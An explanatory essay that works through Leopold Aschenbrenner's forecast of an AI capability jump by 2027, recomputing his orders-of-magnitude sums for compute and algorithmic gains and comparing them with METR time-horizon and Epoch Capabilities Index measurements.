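# Projecting the next capability jump in AI by counting orders of magnitude of effective compute

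## The argument and the terms it uses

Counting orders of magnitude is a way to forecast how capable AI systems will become. The forecaster measures past growth in the inputs to training in factors of ten, notes how much AI systems improved with that growth, and expects a similar improvement when the inputs grow by the same factor again. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the method to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

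Aschenbrenner's reasoning starts from three models by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. GPT-2 (2019) could sometimes write a few plausible sentences, GPT-3 (2020) could do simple useful tasks, and GPT-4 (2023) outscored most high-school students on their own exams. He estimated how much growth in computing and methods produced the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and projected about as much growth again by the end of 2027.

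Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and before that on the economics of growth, according to his biography in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document, which OpenAI saw as leaking sensitive information. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* gives both accounts. He launched an AI investment fund alongside the series, so he has a financial stake in the forecast. The fund lost an estimated $30 billion in July 2026, according to Lutz (2026) in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*. He now expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in 2028, as Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor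 letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*.

The argument breaks down into six premises:

1. The computing that goes into training the largest models, and the efficiency of the methods for training them, each grow at a steady rate.
2. The two kinds of growth multiply, so one number, effective compute, can stand for both.
3. Each tenfold increase in effective compute brings a comparable gain in ability.
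4. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 can therefore serve as a unit of progress.
5. A second unit arrives by the end of 2027.
6. A second unit, on top of GPT-4, could reach an automated researcher: an AI system that does the full job of a researcher or engineer at an AI company.

### Training compute and scaling laws

A language model is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a piece of text, and a procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly so that the model would assign the actual continuation a higher probability. Developers measure the size of a training run by counting the arithmetic operations it takes. One FLOP is one such operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a model's final training, excluding earlier experiments and later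 use of the model.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates total training compute at about six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Making the prediction takes two of the six, and calculating the adjustments to the parameters takes the other four. Training a model with a billion parameters on ten billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

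Numbers like that are easier to compare in powers of ten. An order of magnitude (OOM in Aschenbrenner's shorthand) is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two OOMs. Half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, since 3.2 times 3.2 is roughly ten. Aschenbrenner rounds and writes 3x for 0.5 OOMs and 30x for 1.5. He can "count" OOMs because the scale is logarithmic, so multiplying factors amounts to adding their OOMs.

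Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but mostly continues whatever text it is given. Post-training then shapes the base model for tasks. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training procedure strengthens the behavior that scored well.

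A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its compute, its size or its data. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained many Transformers, the family that includes the GPT models. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary, and the datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. In their fit, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11 percent, provided the developer enlarges the model and the data to suit. This pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. It is an observed pattern with no mathematical guarantee, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and it concerns technical measures such as prediction error rather than what people can do with the model.

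### Effective compute

Developers can improve a model by training it with more compute or by using a better method, which gets more out of each operation. If a new training method reaches the old method's performance with a tenth of the compute, it has a compute multiplier of 10. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the multiplier at compute C as the factor f for which the new method needs C divided by f to match the performance the old method reaches with C. "Method" here includes the design of the network and the recipe for training it, and many researchers count better data as well.

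Effective compute combines the two routes:

E = A × C

log E = log A + log C

C is training compute, and A is the method's compute multiplier relative to a baseline method, for which A equals 1. E is then the compute the baseline method would need to do equally well.

Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁴ FLOP using the baseline method, and the next with 10²⁵ FLOP using a method three times as efficient. The second run uses 10 times as much actual compute and 30 times as much effective compute, or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In orders of magnitude, the increase is 1 from compute plus 0.48 from efficiency, or about 1.5. The factor of three for efficiency means that the baseline method would have needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the new model, but nobody carried out that run.

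*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective compute is relative, and that calculating it requires first choosing how to measure the two methods' level of performance, such as by prediction error or test score. The same innovation may have a different multiplier under each measure.

The idea is older than Aschenbrenner's essay. Hernandez and Brown, at OpenAI, applied it to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They trained newer networks until each did as well as AlexNet, the 2012 system that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, and found that by 2019 this took 44 times less compute. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this by the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, or 6.9 orders of magnitude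 (5.5 plus 1.4). They flagged this combined estimate as the most speculative part of their paper.

Most people in the field seem to picture the formula as a graph of performance against training compute, with compute marked off in orders of magnitude. A given method traces a single rising curve. A better method reaches each level of performance with less compute, so its curve is the old one shifted left by log A. The horizontal gap between the curves is the compute saved at a given level of performance, and the vertical gap is the performance gained at a given amount of compute. Epoch AI, a research group whose estimates Aschenbrenner relies on, draws the same diagram in its newsletter *Gradient Updates*, but warns that this assumes the two curves are parallel. If they are not, A itself depends on C.

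### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner counts better methods in A if they produce a better base model for the same compute. He calls the rest "unhobbling", meaning changes that release abilities a base model already has. He compares an early chatbot to a person who has to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Prompting the model to write out its reasoning step by step ("chain of thought") removes that handicap, and Aschenbrenner estimated that this helps on mathematics and reasoning problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute.

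His other examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the kind they prefer. He also lists longer inputs, access to tools such as a web browser or a way to run code, and scaffolding, which is software around the model that has it draft a plan, propose several solutions and criticise them before it answers. To show that these can together improve performance a lot, Aschenbrenner cites results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on tasks that a model must carry out by itself over several steps. The GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5 percent of them, and the version that OpenAI first released succeeded on 20 percent. Better post-training, tools and scaffolding raised the figure to nearly 40 percent with the same base model.

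Aschenbrenner judged unhobbling to be roughly as important as the other two drivers, but he saw no good way to express it in the same units. His totals in orders of magnitude therefore describe only base models and leave out the further gains from unhobbling.

### From the premises to 2027

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, half from compute and half from algorithms, or four in four years. Aschenbrenner expected spending on computers to grow somewhat faster than that trend, and his best guess for the four years after GPT-4 was about five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000), compared with 4.5 to 6 for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

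Premise 3 converts those factors into ability, and in its simplest form it is a straight line. Let P be performance on some suitable scale, and let a and b be constants:

P = a + b × log E

If effective compute rises from E₁ to E₂, performance rises by b × (log E₂ − log E₁), so the gain depends only on the ratio of E₂ to E₁. Five orders of magnitude add 5b to performance whether the starting point is a model like GPT-2 or GPT-4. This justifies premise 4, which uses an old jump to measure a new one.

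Aschenbrenner doesn't write down such an equation. He describes the extrapolation as rough and qualitative, and he states the size of the jump in school years, from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. But he claims that models get better "predictably, reliably" with each order of magnitude, and that this is true of tests of ability as well as prediction error, if the graph uses the right scale. His example is GPT-4's launch, where OpenAI showed performance on coding problems following a regular curve over six orders of magnitude of compute.

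Premise 6 is a different kind of claim, because the trend lines don't show how much effective compute an AI researcher would require. Aschenbrenner supports it by appealing to unhobbling, and he names three things that a 2024 model lacked. It started each task with no knowledge of the company or the project, it could not use a computer the way a person does, and it could not think for long. He estimates that GPT-4 made good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning, which he equates with a few minutes of human thought, whereas a project of several months would take millions. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude in the compute a model uses while working on a problem. To estimate the effect of closing it, he used a result from experiments that Jones published in 2021 on the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 orders of magnitude of extra thinking made up for one of training. At a similar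 rate, four orders of magnitude of thinking would equal roughly three of pretraining, or very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

He deliberately defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) in terms of AI research, as a system that could fully do his own job or his friends' jobs. He expected millions of such systems to remove the remaining obstacles to automating everything else.

He conceded that the error bars are large. Companies might run out of internet text before they learn to train on less of it, unhobbling might get no further than expert chatbots, or the trends might break.

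In an addendum, Aschenbrenner says he used to find it suspicious to single out the 2020s as the decade for AGI. He changed his mind when he decided that the real uncertainty is how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI takes, and that years matter only for how many they add. Moore's law, the long trend of improvement in computer chips, yielded 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade at its fastest. He expected the 2020s to add more than ten orders of magnitude of effective compute. If nobody knows how many AGI takes, a decade that adds that many is more likely to reach it than the slower decades before and after. The pace cannot last, because a computing cluster that costs hundreds of billions of dollars is already near the limit of what companies, or whole economies, can pay for. If the present burst of growth does not lead to AGI within five to ten years, he wrote, AGI "might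 be a long way out".

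## Counting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and on to 2027

Aschenbrenner adds up orders of magnitude twice, once for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and once for the years from GPT-4 to the end of 2027. Both sums are short enough to redo by hand, and doing so shows that the rounding matters.

### Physical compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4

*From GPT-4 to AGI* bases its first sum on Epoch AI's 2024 estimates of training compute. A later version of Epoch AI's database lists GPT-2's training compute at about half the earlier figure.

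| Model | Release | Aschenbrenner's figure (FLOP) | Later Epoch AI estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 4 × 10²¹ | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | about 3 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Estimates of GPT-4's training compute span a wide range because OpenAI did not disclose the figure. Epoch AI calculated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the hardware and the length of the training run, and labels its estimate low-precision.

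Aschenbrenner's figures convert into orders of magnitude as follows:

GPT-2 to GPT-3: log₁₀ 75 ≈ 1.9

GPT-3 to GPT-4: log₁₀ 27 ≈ 1.4, up to log₁₀ 133 ≈ 2.1

GPT-2 to GPT-4: log₁₀ 2,000 ≈ 3.3, up to log₁₀ 10,000 = 4

He rounds the two steps to 2 and 1.5–2 orders of magnitude, for a total of 3.5 to 4. He also gives the increase as 3,000 to 10,000 times, although the low end of his table works out to 2,000. The difference is 0.2 orders of magnitude, which is small compared with the uncertainty about GPT-4. Epoch AI's later estimates imply a factor of about 11,000, or 4.0 orders of magnitude, at the top of his range.

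### Algorithmic gains before GPT-4

The leading companies do not publish how efficient their methods are, so Aschenbrenner had to infer the gain from better algorithms. He put it at 1 to 2 orders of magnitude, based mostly on published research suggesting that algorithms improve by about half an order of magnitude a year. Over the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, that makes 2 orders of magnitude. In a footnote, he gives two reasons for a lower figure. GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, with few new methods, and GPT-4 had already finished its pretraining in 2022. That leaves about two years of progress, or 1 order of magnitude, which he calls a conservative lower bound.

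He checks this against publicly known improvements. One is the Chinchilla scaling law, published by DeepMind in 2022. It holds that developers should increase a model's parameters and its training data in equal proportion. Earlier developers had made their models too large for the amount of data. By Aschenbrenner's estimate, correcting this cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 at GPT-3's scale, and by more at larger scales. He also cites a comparison between a GPT-3-style network and one with several years' worth of small published changes, which implies a factor of 6, at least for small models. If the two gains do not overlap, they multiply to 18, or about 1.3 orders of magnitude. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* gives a higher estimate, a 170-fold reduction (2.2 orders of magnitude) in the compute OpenAI would need for a GPT-3-level model, but it counts all improvements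 up to the time of writing, not only those used in GPT-4.

His other evidence is prices. At its release GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens. GPT-4, a far better model, cost $30 per million tokens of input and $60 per million tokens of output. To get from there to an algorithmic gain, he reasons roughly like this:

1. The cost of running a model is proportional to its number of parameters.
2. Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of parameters grows with the square root of effective compute. A hundredfold increase in effective compute should therefore make a model ten times as large and ten times as expensive to run.
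3. The price stayed about the same, so algorithmic improvements must have cancelled the increase.
4. The cancelled part is half of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

In the notation of the previous section, log A = ½ log E. Since log E = log A + log C, log A equals log C. The algorithmic gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then equal the growth in physical compute, which was 1.4 to 2.1 orders of magnitude.

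Aschenbrenner himself calls this calculation very naive. Some improvements make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, and others do the reverse. Prices also depend on the seller's profit margin and the cost of chips. The calculation also fits poorly with the compute figures. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, so under the Chinchilla rule it should have had about eight times as many parameters even without any algorithmic gain. On that reading, the flat price is evidence of an eightfold saving in running costs (0.9 orders of magnitude), but only weak evidence about training. The price comparison makes substantial gains likely, but it can't show whether they were 1 order of magnitude or 2.

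The same goes for the most dramatic number in this part of the essay. Aschenbrenner estimates that the cost of getting about half the questions right on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, fell almost a thousandfold in less than two years. He multiplies two estimates to get a 600-fold fall, or 2.8 orders of magnitude. The first is a 20-fold fall from Minerva, a Google model from 2022, to GPT-4. It relies on a friend's guess at what Minerva cost to run, and on Minerva having made 64 attempts at every question and given its most common answer. The second is a 30-fold fall from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheap Google model from 2024, which he deliberately set below the 57- to 85-fold difference in list prices. He warns that running costs may not track training costs, and he leaves this number out of his sum.

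With 3.5 to 4 from compute and 1 to 2 from algorithms, the first jump comes to 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude.

### The forward sum

Aschenbrenner thought physical compute would very likely grow by another 2 orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, which would require a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He thought growth of close to 3 orders of magnitude was plausible, with a cluster costing $100 billion or more.

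*Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, gives the projection behind these figures. It equates GPT-4's cluster with about 10,000 H100s, a later Nvidia chip, and assumes the largest cluster grows by half an order of magnitude a year from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. Total growth is then 1 order of magnitude by about 2024, 2 by about 2026 and 3 by about 2028, so the projection for the end of 2027 is close to the upper figure.

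Construction plans support the same projection. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 runs of GPT-4's size each month by the end of 2027. If a company gave the whole site to a single run for the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took to train, that run could use about 700 times GPT-4's training compute, or 2.8 orders of magnitude more.

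Aschenbrenner projects that better algorithms will add 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, with a best guess of 2, which continues the old trend for four years. He expects improvements to become harder to find, but he also expects companies to spend much more looking for them. The high end allows for a breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer, which he values very roughly at a factor of ten. He points out that prices kept falling after GPT-4. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, cost a sixth as much as GPT-4 for input and a quarter as much for output.

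The total ranges from 3 (2 + 1) to 6 (3 + 3) orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner's best guess is about 5, somewhat above the midpoint.

### Four orders of magnitude or five

The two trends give only four orders of magnitude in four years, a factor of 10,000, but the essay's headline number is 100,000. Aschenbrenner illustrates the larger number by supposing that GPT-4 took three months to train and that a leading company could train a GPT-4-level model in about a minute in 2027. With four orders of magnitude, the training would take about 13 minutes.

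He does not explain the difference. His best guess for algorithms is 2 orders of magnitude, so a total of 5 leaves 3 for physical compute. Reaching 3 requires the $100 billion cluster he called plausible, not just the smaller one he called very likely.

The calendar accounts for much of the gap. The end of 2027 is not four years after GPT-4 but 4.8 years after its release, and 5.4 years after it finished training. Rounding accounts for some of the rest. Half an order of magnitude a year means growth of 3.2 times a year, but Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models*, from May 2024, recommended 4 to 5 times a year, which is 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude. (For the largest language models since 2020, Epoch AI puts growth at about 5 times a year.) The total depends on which of these a forecaster uses:

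4 years × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4.0

4 years × (0.65 + 0.5) = 4.6

4.8 years × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4.8

5.4 years × (0.5 + 0.5) = 5.4

4.8 years × (0.65 + 0.5) = 5.5

It is therefore reasonable to project from the trends a gain of five orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, but not within four years unless spending accelerates. The 5.4-year projection requires only that the new model finish training by the end of 2027. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training it, and a similar delay would put the new model's release in the middle of 2028.

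### Why compute grew faster before GPT-4

Physical compute grew by about 0.9 orders of magnitude a year between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-4, nearly twice the rate Aschenbrenner projects.

Most of the excess came at the beginning. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, compute grew by 1.9 orders of magnitude in 15 months, or 1.5 a year. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, using Epoch AI's point estimate for GPT-4, it grew by 1.8 orders of magnitude in 2.8 years. That is about 0.66 a year, or 4.6 times a year, which is within the 4 to 5 times that Epoch AI recommends.

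OpenAI could scale up its language models so fast at first because GPT-2 was a small experiment by the company's standards. OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game *Dota 2*, took 6.7 × 10²² FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. That is 35 times as much as GPT-2, and OpenAI published the system in December 2019, before GPT-3 came out. So around 1.5 orders of magnitude of the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-3 only brought language models up to the compute OpenAI had already used on a game. OpenAI's largest training run grew by 2.5 orders of magnitude from OpenAI Five to GPT-4, compared with 4 from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

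The rest of the field followed a similar path. Epoch AI found that growth in the ten largest language models slowed to about 5 times a year around mid-2020, close to GPT-3's launch, once they had caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Aschenbrenner acknowledges the slowdown too. He calls the step to GPT-3 an unusual "overhang", in which OpenAI went from a small experiment to using a whole data centre, and says that each later model required a new and much bigger cluster.

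Language models can't catch up a second time, so repeating the first jump's growth in physical compute takes much longer than four years. Aschenbrenner's table has the largest cluster reaching 4 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's in about 2030, at a cost of more than a trillion dollars. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* gives the same date, based on power, chips, data and delays within the hardware. It concludes that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030, which would exceed GPT-4 by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. A second jump in 2027 therefore has to get more of its growth from algorithms than the first one did.

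### How the second jump compares with the first

The table compares the two jumps. In each sum, the first number is the gain from physical compute and the second is the gain from algorithms, both in orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner gives only a range for the first jump, so the central rows use the midpoints.

| Inputs | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 | Second jump relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
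| Low | 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 67% |
| Central, four years on trend | 3.75 + 1.5 = 5.25 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 76% |
| Central, Aschenbrenner's best guess | 3.75 + 1.5 = 5.25 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 95% |
| High | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 100% |

In no row is the second jump larger than the first. By his best guess, the two are nearly equal. If growth stays on trend for four years, the second jump falls 1.25 orders of magnitude short, so the 2027 model would have about an eighteenth of the effective compute needed to match the first jump.

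Pairing low with low and high with high also makes the comparison look more certain than it is. The pairing makes some sense for algorithms, because if researchers have overestimated the past rate of progress, they have probably overestimated the future rate too. But the size of GPT-4's training run doesn't help predict how much companies will spend in 2027. If we instead pair the low estimate for one jump with the high estimate for the other, the second jump could be anywhere from half the size of the first (3 orders of magnitude against 6) to a third larger (6 against 4.5).

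Physical compute supplied about 70 percent of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in the central case, but it supplies only 50 to 60 percent of the projected jump to 2027. The forecast therefore depends more on algorithmic progress, for which the evidence is weaker.

Uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute matters twice when checking the forecast against later models, because GPT-4 is both the end of the first jump and the start of the second. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁸ FLOP in 2027. If GPT-4 took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, physical compute will have grown by 3.1 orders of magnitude since GPT-4, which is 94 percent of the 3.3 from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If GPT-4 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, physical compute will have grown by 2.4 orders of magnitude, which is only 60 percent of the 4 from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

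A more basic difficulty is that there has been only one such jump. We can't tell from a single case how much the gain from five orders of magnitude varies, so the forecast has no error bar for its most important step. GPT-3 divides the jump into two steps, but they differ in size and makeup. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was 1.9 orders of magnitude, nearly all of it physical compute. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 2.4 to 4.1 if we include Aschenbrenner's estimates of algorithmic gains. If equal steps bring equal gains, GPT-4 should have improved on GPT-3 by 1.3 to 2.2 times as much as GPT-3 improved on GPT-2, but labels such as "elementary schooler" are too loose to check that.

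The predicted date also depends on which jump between models is used as the unit. A forecaster who used the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, instead of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and assumed that effective compute would grow by one order of magnitude a year after GPT-4's release, would have expected the next jump of that size between the middle of 2025 and the spring of 2027.

Neither total includes unhobbling. During the same four years, OpenAI went from releasing base models to releasing a chatbot, and part of what impressed people about GPT-4 came from that change. Aschenbrenner expects a comparable change, from chatbot to agent, to accompany the second jump. The unit is therefore 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude plus an improvement that nobody has measured. A second jump of the same size in effective compute would match the first in ability only if the second round of unhobbling helped about as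 much.

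## How large the capability jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was

Orders of magnitude of effective compute measure only the inputs to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Forecasting the next jump also requires an estimate of how much capability improved. Situational Awareness estimates this with a rough comparison to school ages, in which GPT-2 was a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler.

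### From preschooler to high-schooler

The evidence for these labels is historical and mixes anecdotes with test results. In 2019, GPT-2 impressed people with a heavily selected story about unicorns in the Andes and a semi-coherent paragraph about the Civil War that was the best of ten tries. Its summaries of articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the text. It had trouble counting to five. Given the start of a numbered list of ten favourite animals, it wrote eight entries, including "Frog with large leaves, hopefully black".

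GPT-3 could pick up a simple task from a few examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting). It corrected grammar, did very basic arithmetic, wrote simple code and told stories that stayed coherent over several paragraphs. Businesses found a few narrow uses for it, such as writing marketing copy.

Aschenbrenner notes that GPT-4 beat the vast majority of high-school students on tests from the SAT to the AP exams, which cover college-level courses. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored well below the median person on many of the same tests. The economist Bryan Caplan gave GPT-3.5 a D on his midterm. In January 2023 he bet that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029, but GPT-4 got one two months later.

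Aschenbrenner calls the comparison with children "highly imperfect" and GPT-4's abilities "somewhat uneven". He thinks the unevenness comes mostly from the ways in which models are still hobbled, but it is large even by his own figures. Before its release, GPT-4 solved 42.5 percent of the problems in MATH, slightly more than a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics (about 40 percent). It solved only about 2 percent of the real software engineering tasks in SWE-bench. GPT-2 was uneven too. It could write a paragraph about the Civil War, which no preschooler can do, but had trouble counting to five, which many preschoolers can do. The school age you assign to a model therefore depends on which tasks you look at.

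The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this objection in *AGI by 2027?*, the day after the essay came out. He wrote that GPT-4 does some things better than a smart high-schooler and some worse, but "very few reliably". Even if it had a robot body, he wouldn't hire it for most jobs high-schoolers do, such as lifeguarding or restaurant work. These job examples are a weak argument against Aschenbrenner, who sets robotics aside and is concerned with remote work. Reliability matters more, because a model can score well on an exam and still fail in unpredictable ways that an employer can't ignore.

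Even if the labels were accurate, they would only rank the models, and the forecast depends on how far apart the models are. Aschenbrenner treats school ages as distances when he remarks that AI is developing at about three times the pace of a child. The models went from age 4 to age 17, a gap of 13 years, in four years. Four more years at three times a child's pace would add 12 years and put the 2027 model at age 29.

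But age alone doesn't make someone an AI researcher. Nearly every preschooler reaches high school, while very few high-schoolers become leading experts, which suggests that the jump from high-schooler to expert is larger than the jump from preschooler to high-schooler. However, a 17-year-old's mind is much closer to a 29-year-old's than to a 4-year-old's, which suggests that it is smaller. The essay doesn't settle which comparison is the right one.

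A single test covers too narrow a range of difficulty to measure the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The best models scored about 5 percent on MATH in 2021 and over 90 percent by 2024, so the test could measure progress for only about three years. Models would have reached the top scores on an easier test before GPT-4, and GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score near zero on a harder one. METR and Epoch AI have each built a scale that covers a much wider range of difficulty, which researchers need to compare models this far apart.

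### Measuring the jump in task length

METR's scale is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated it as follows:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each.
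2. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, although for 21 tasks METR's researchers had to estimate it.
3. Each model tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as either a success or a failure.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.

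The curve is a logistic function:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the model's probability of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The fit gives each model its own h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A model with a five-minute horizon has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person five minutes, however long the model itself takes.

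GPT-2's horizon was estimated at 2 seconds. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists METR's estimates for its successors as 9 seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4. So the horizon grew about 130-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or seven doublings.

If each order of magnitude of effective compute brings the same gain, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 should be 1.3 to 2.2 times as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Measured in doublings of the time horizon, it was 2.7 times as large (5.2 doublings against 1.9). That is more than the compute estimates predict, but the measurements at the low end are too imprecise to draw a firm conclusion from the difference. The 95 percent interval for the time horizon runs from practically zero to 8 seconds for GPT-2, and from 2.5 to 10 minutes for GPT-4.

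The early estimates required several workarounds. GPT-2 could not take in enough text to work with the software that METR uses to run its agents, so Kwa and colleagues entered a zero for every task in the two longer sets. OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3, so they used davinci-002, which OpenAI advertises as equivalent. The zeros for GPT-2 seem safe, because davinci-002 is a much better model and also scored zero on those tasks. Some of the shortest tasks are multiple choice with a 25 percent chance of guessing right, but the fitted curve makes no allowance for guessing. This probably makes GPT-2 and GPT-3 look a little better than they are, though the effect on the overall trend is small.

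I would worry more about the clocks, if the aim is to compare 2 seconds with 5 minutes.

METR's staff timed the shortest tasks with a tool that started the clock only after they had read the general instructions, while contractors' times for the longer tasks included reading the instructions. When METR reviewed recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, it found that they often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If half of GPT-4's five minutes is such overhead, the jump shrinks to about 65-fold, or six doublings. There are also few tasks between half a minute and four minutes long, a range that the jump to GPT-4 spans.

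The choice of tasks matters about as much. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, and GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. METR did not re-estimate GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, because doing so would have required major changes to the software. Combining the new figure for GPT-4 with the old one for GPT-2 gives a jump of about 90-fold, or 6.5 doublings. METR corrected another mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, according to the update log of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the January figure of 3.5 minutes is not final either. In both versions, task length still grew by around two orders of magnitude, for an increase of 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude in effective compute.

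GPT-4's time horizon of about five minutes applies to software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, not to work in general. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Measuring capability by time horizon turns "another jump of the same size" into a definite prediction. Multiplying GPT-4's horizon by the same factor again gives about 5 hours on the revised figures and 12 hours on the original ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached an estimated 5.3 hours in November 2025. Aschenbrenner compared the same two models by school age, and on that basis he expected the next jump to produce an agent that works independently for weeks.

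### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model and does not use human working time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. No model has been tested on every benchmark, but the method can still compare two models with no benchmark in common through other models that share benchmarks with each.

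Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply it separates models with capabilities near D. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without using compute or release dates.

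A ten-point gain in ECI can look modest or huge, depending on the benchmark. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should therefore go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

The ECI scale is arbitrary. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty does not change C − D, so the predictions stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. The data cannot determine the scale, so Epoch AI sets it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. If it had assigned them 0 and 1 instead, GPT-4's score would be −0.21 rather than 125.8. So a 20 percent higher ECI does not mean that a model is 20 percent more capable. The scores can only be used to compare one difference in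 capability with another.

The ECI has no score for GPT-2, so it cannot measure the full jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The regular index leaves out models from before 2023 because they have too few benchmark results. Epoch AI relaxed this rule for its study of past trends, but found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020 and began the series in December 2021. The series includes neither GPT-2 nor the original GPT-3. Its closest substitute is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) starts later, with GPT-3.5.

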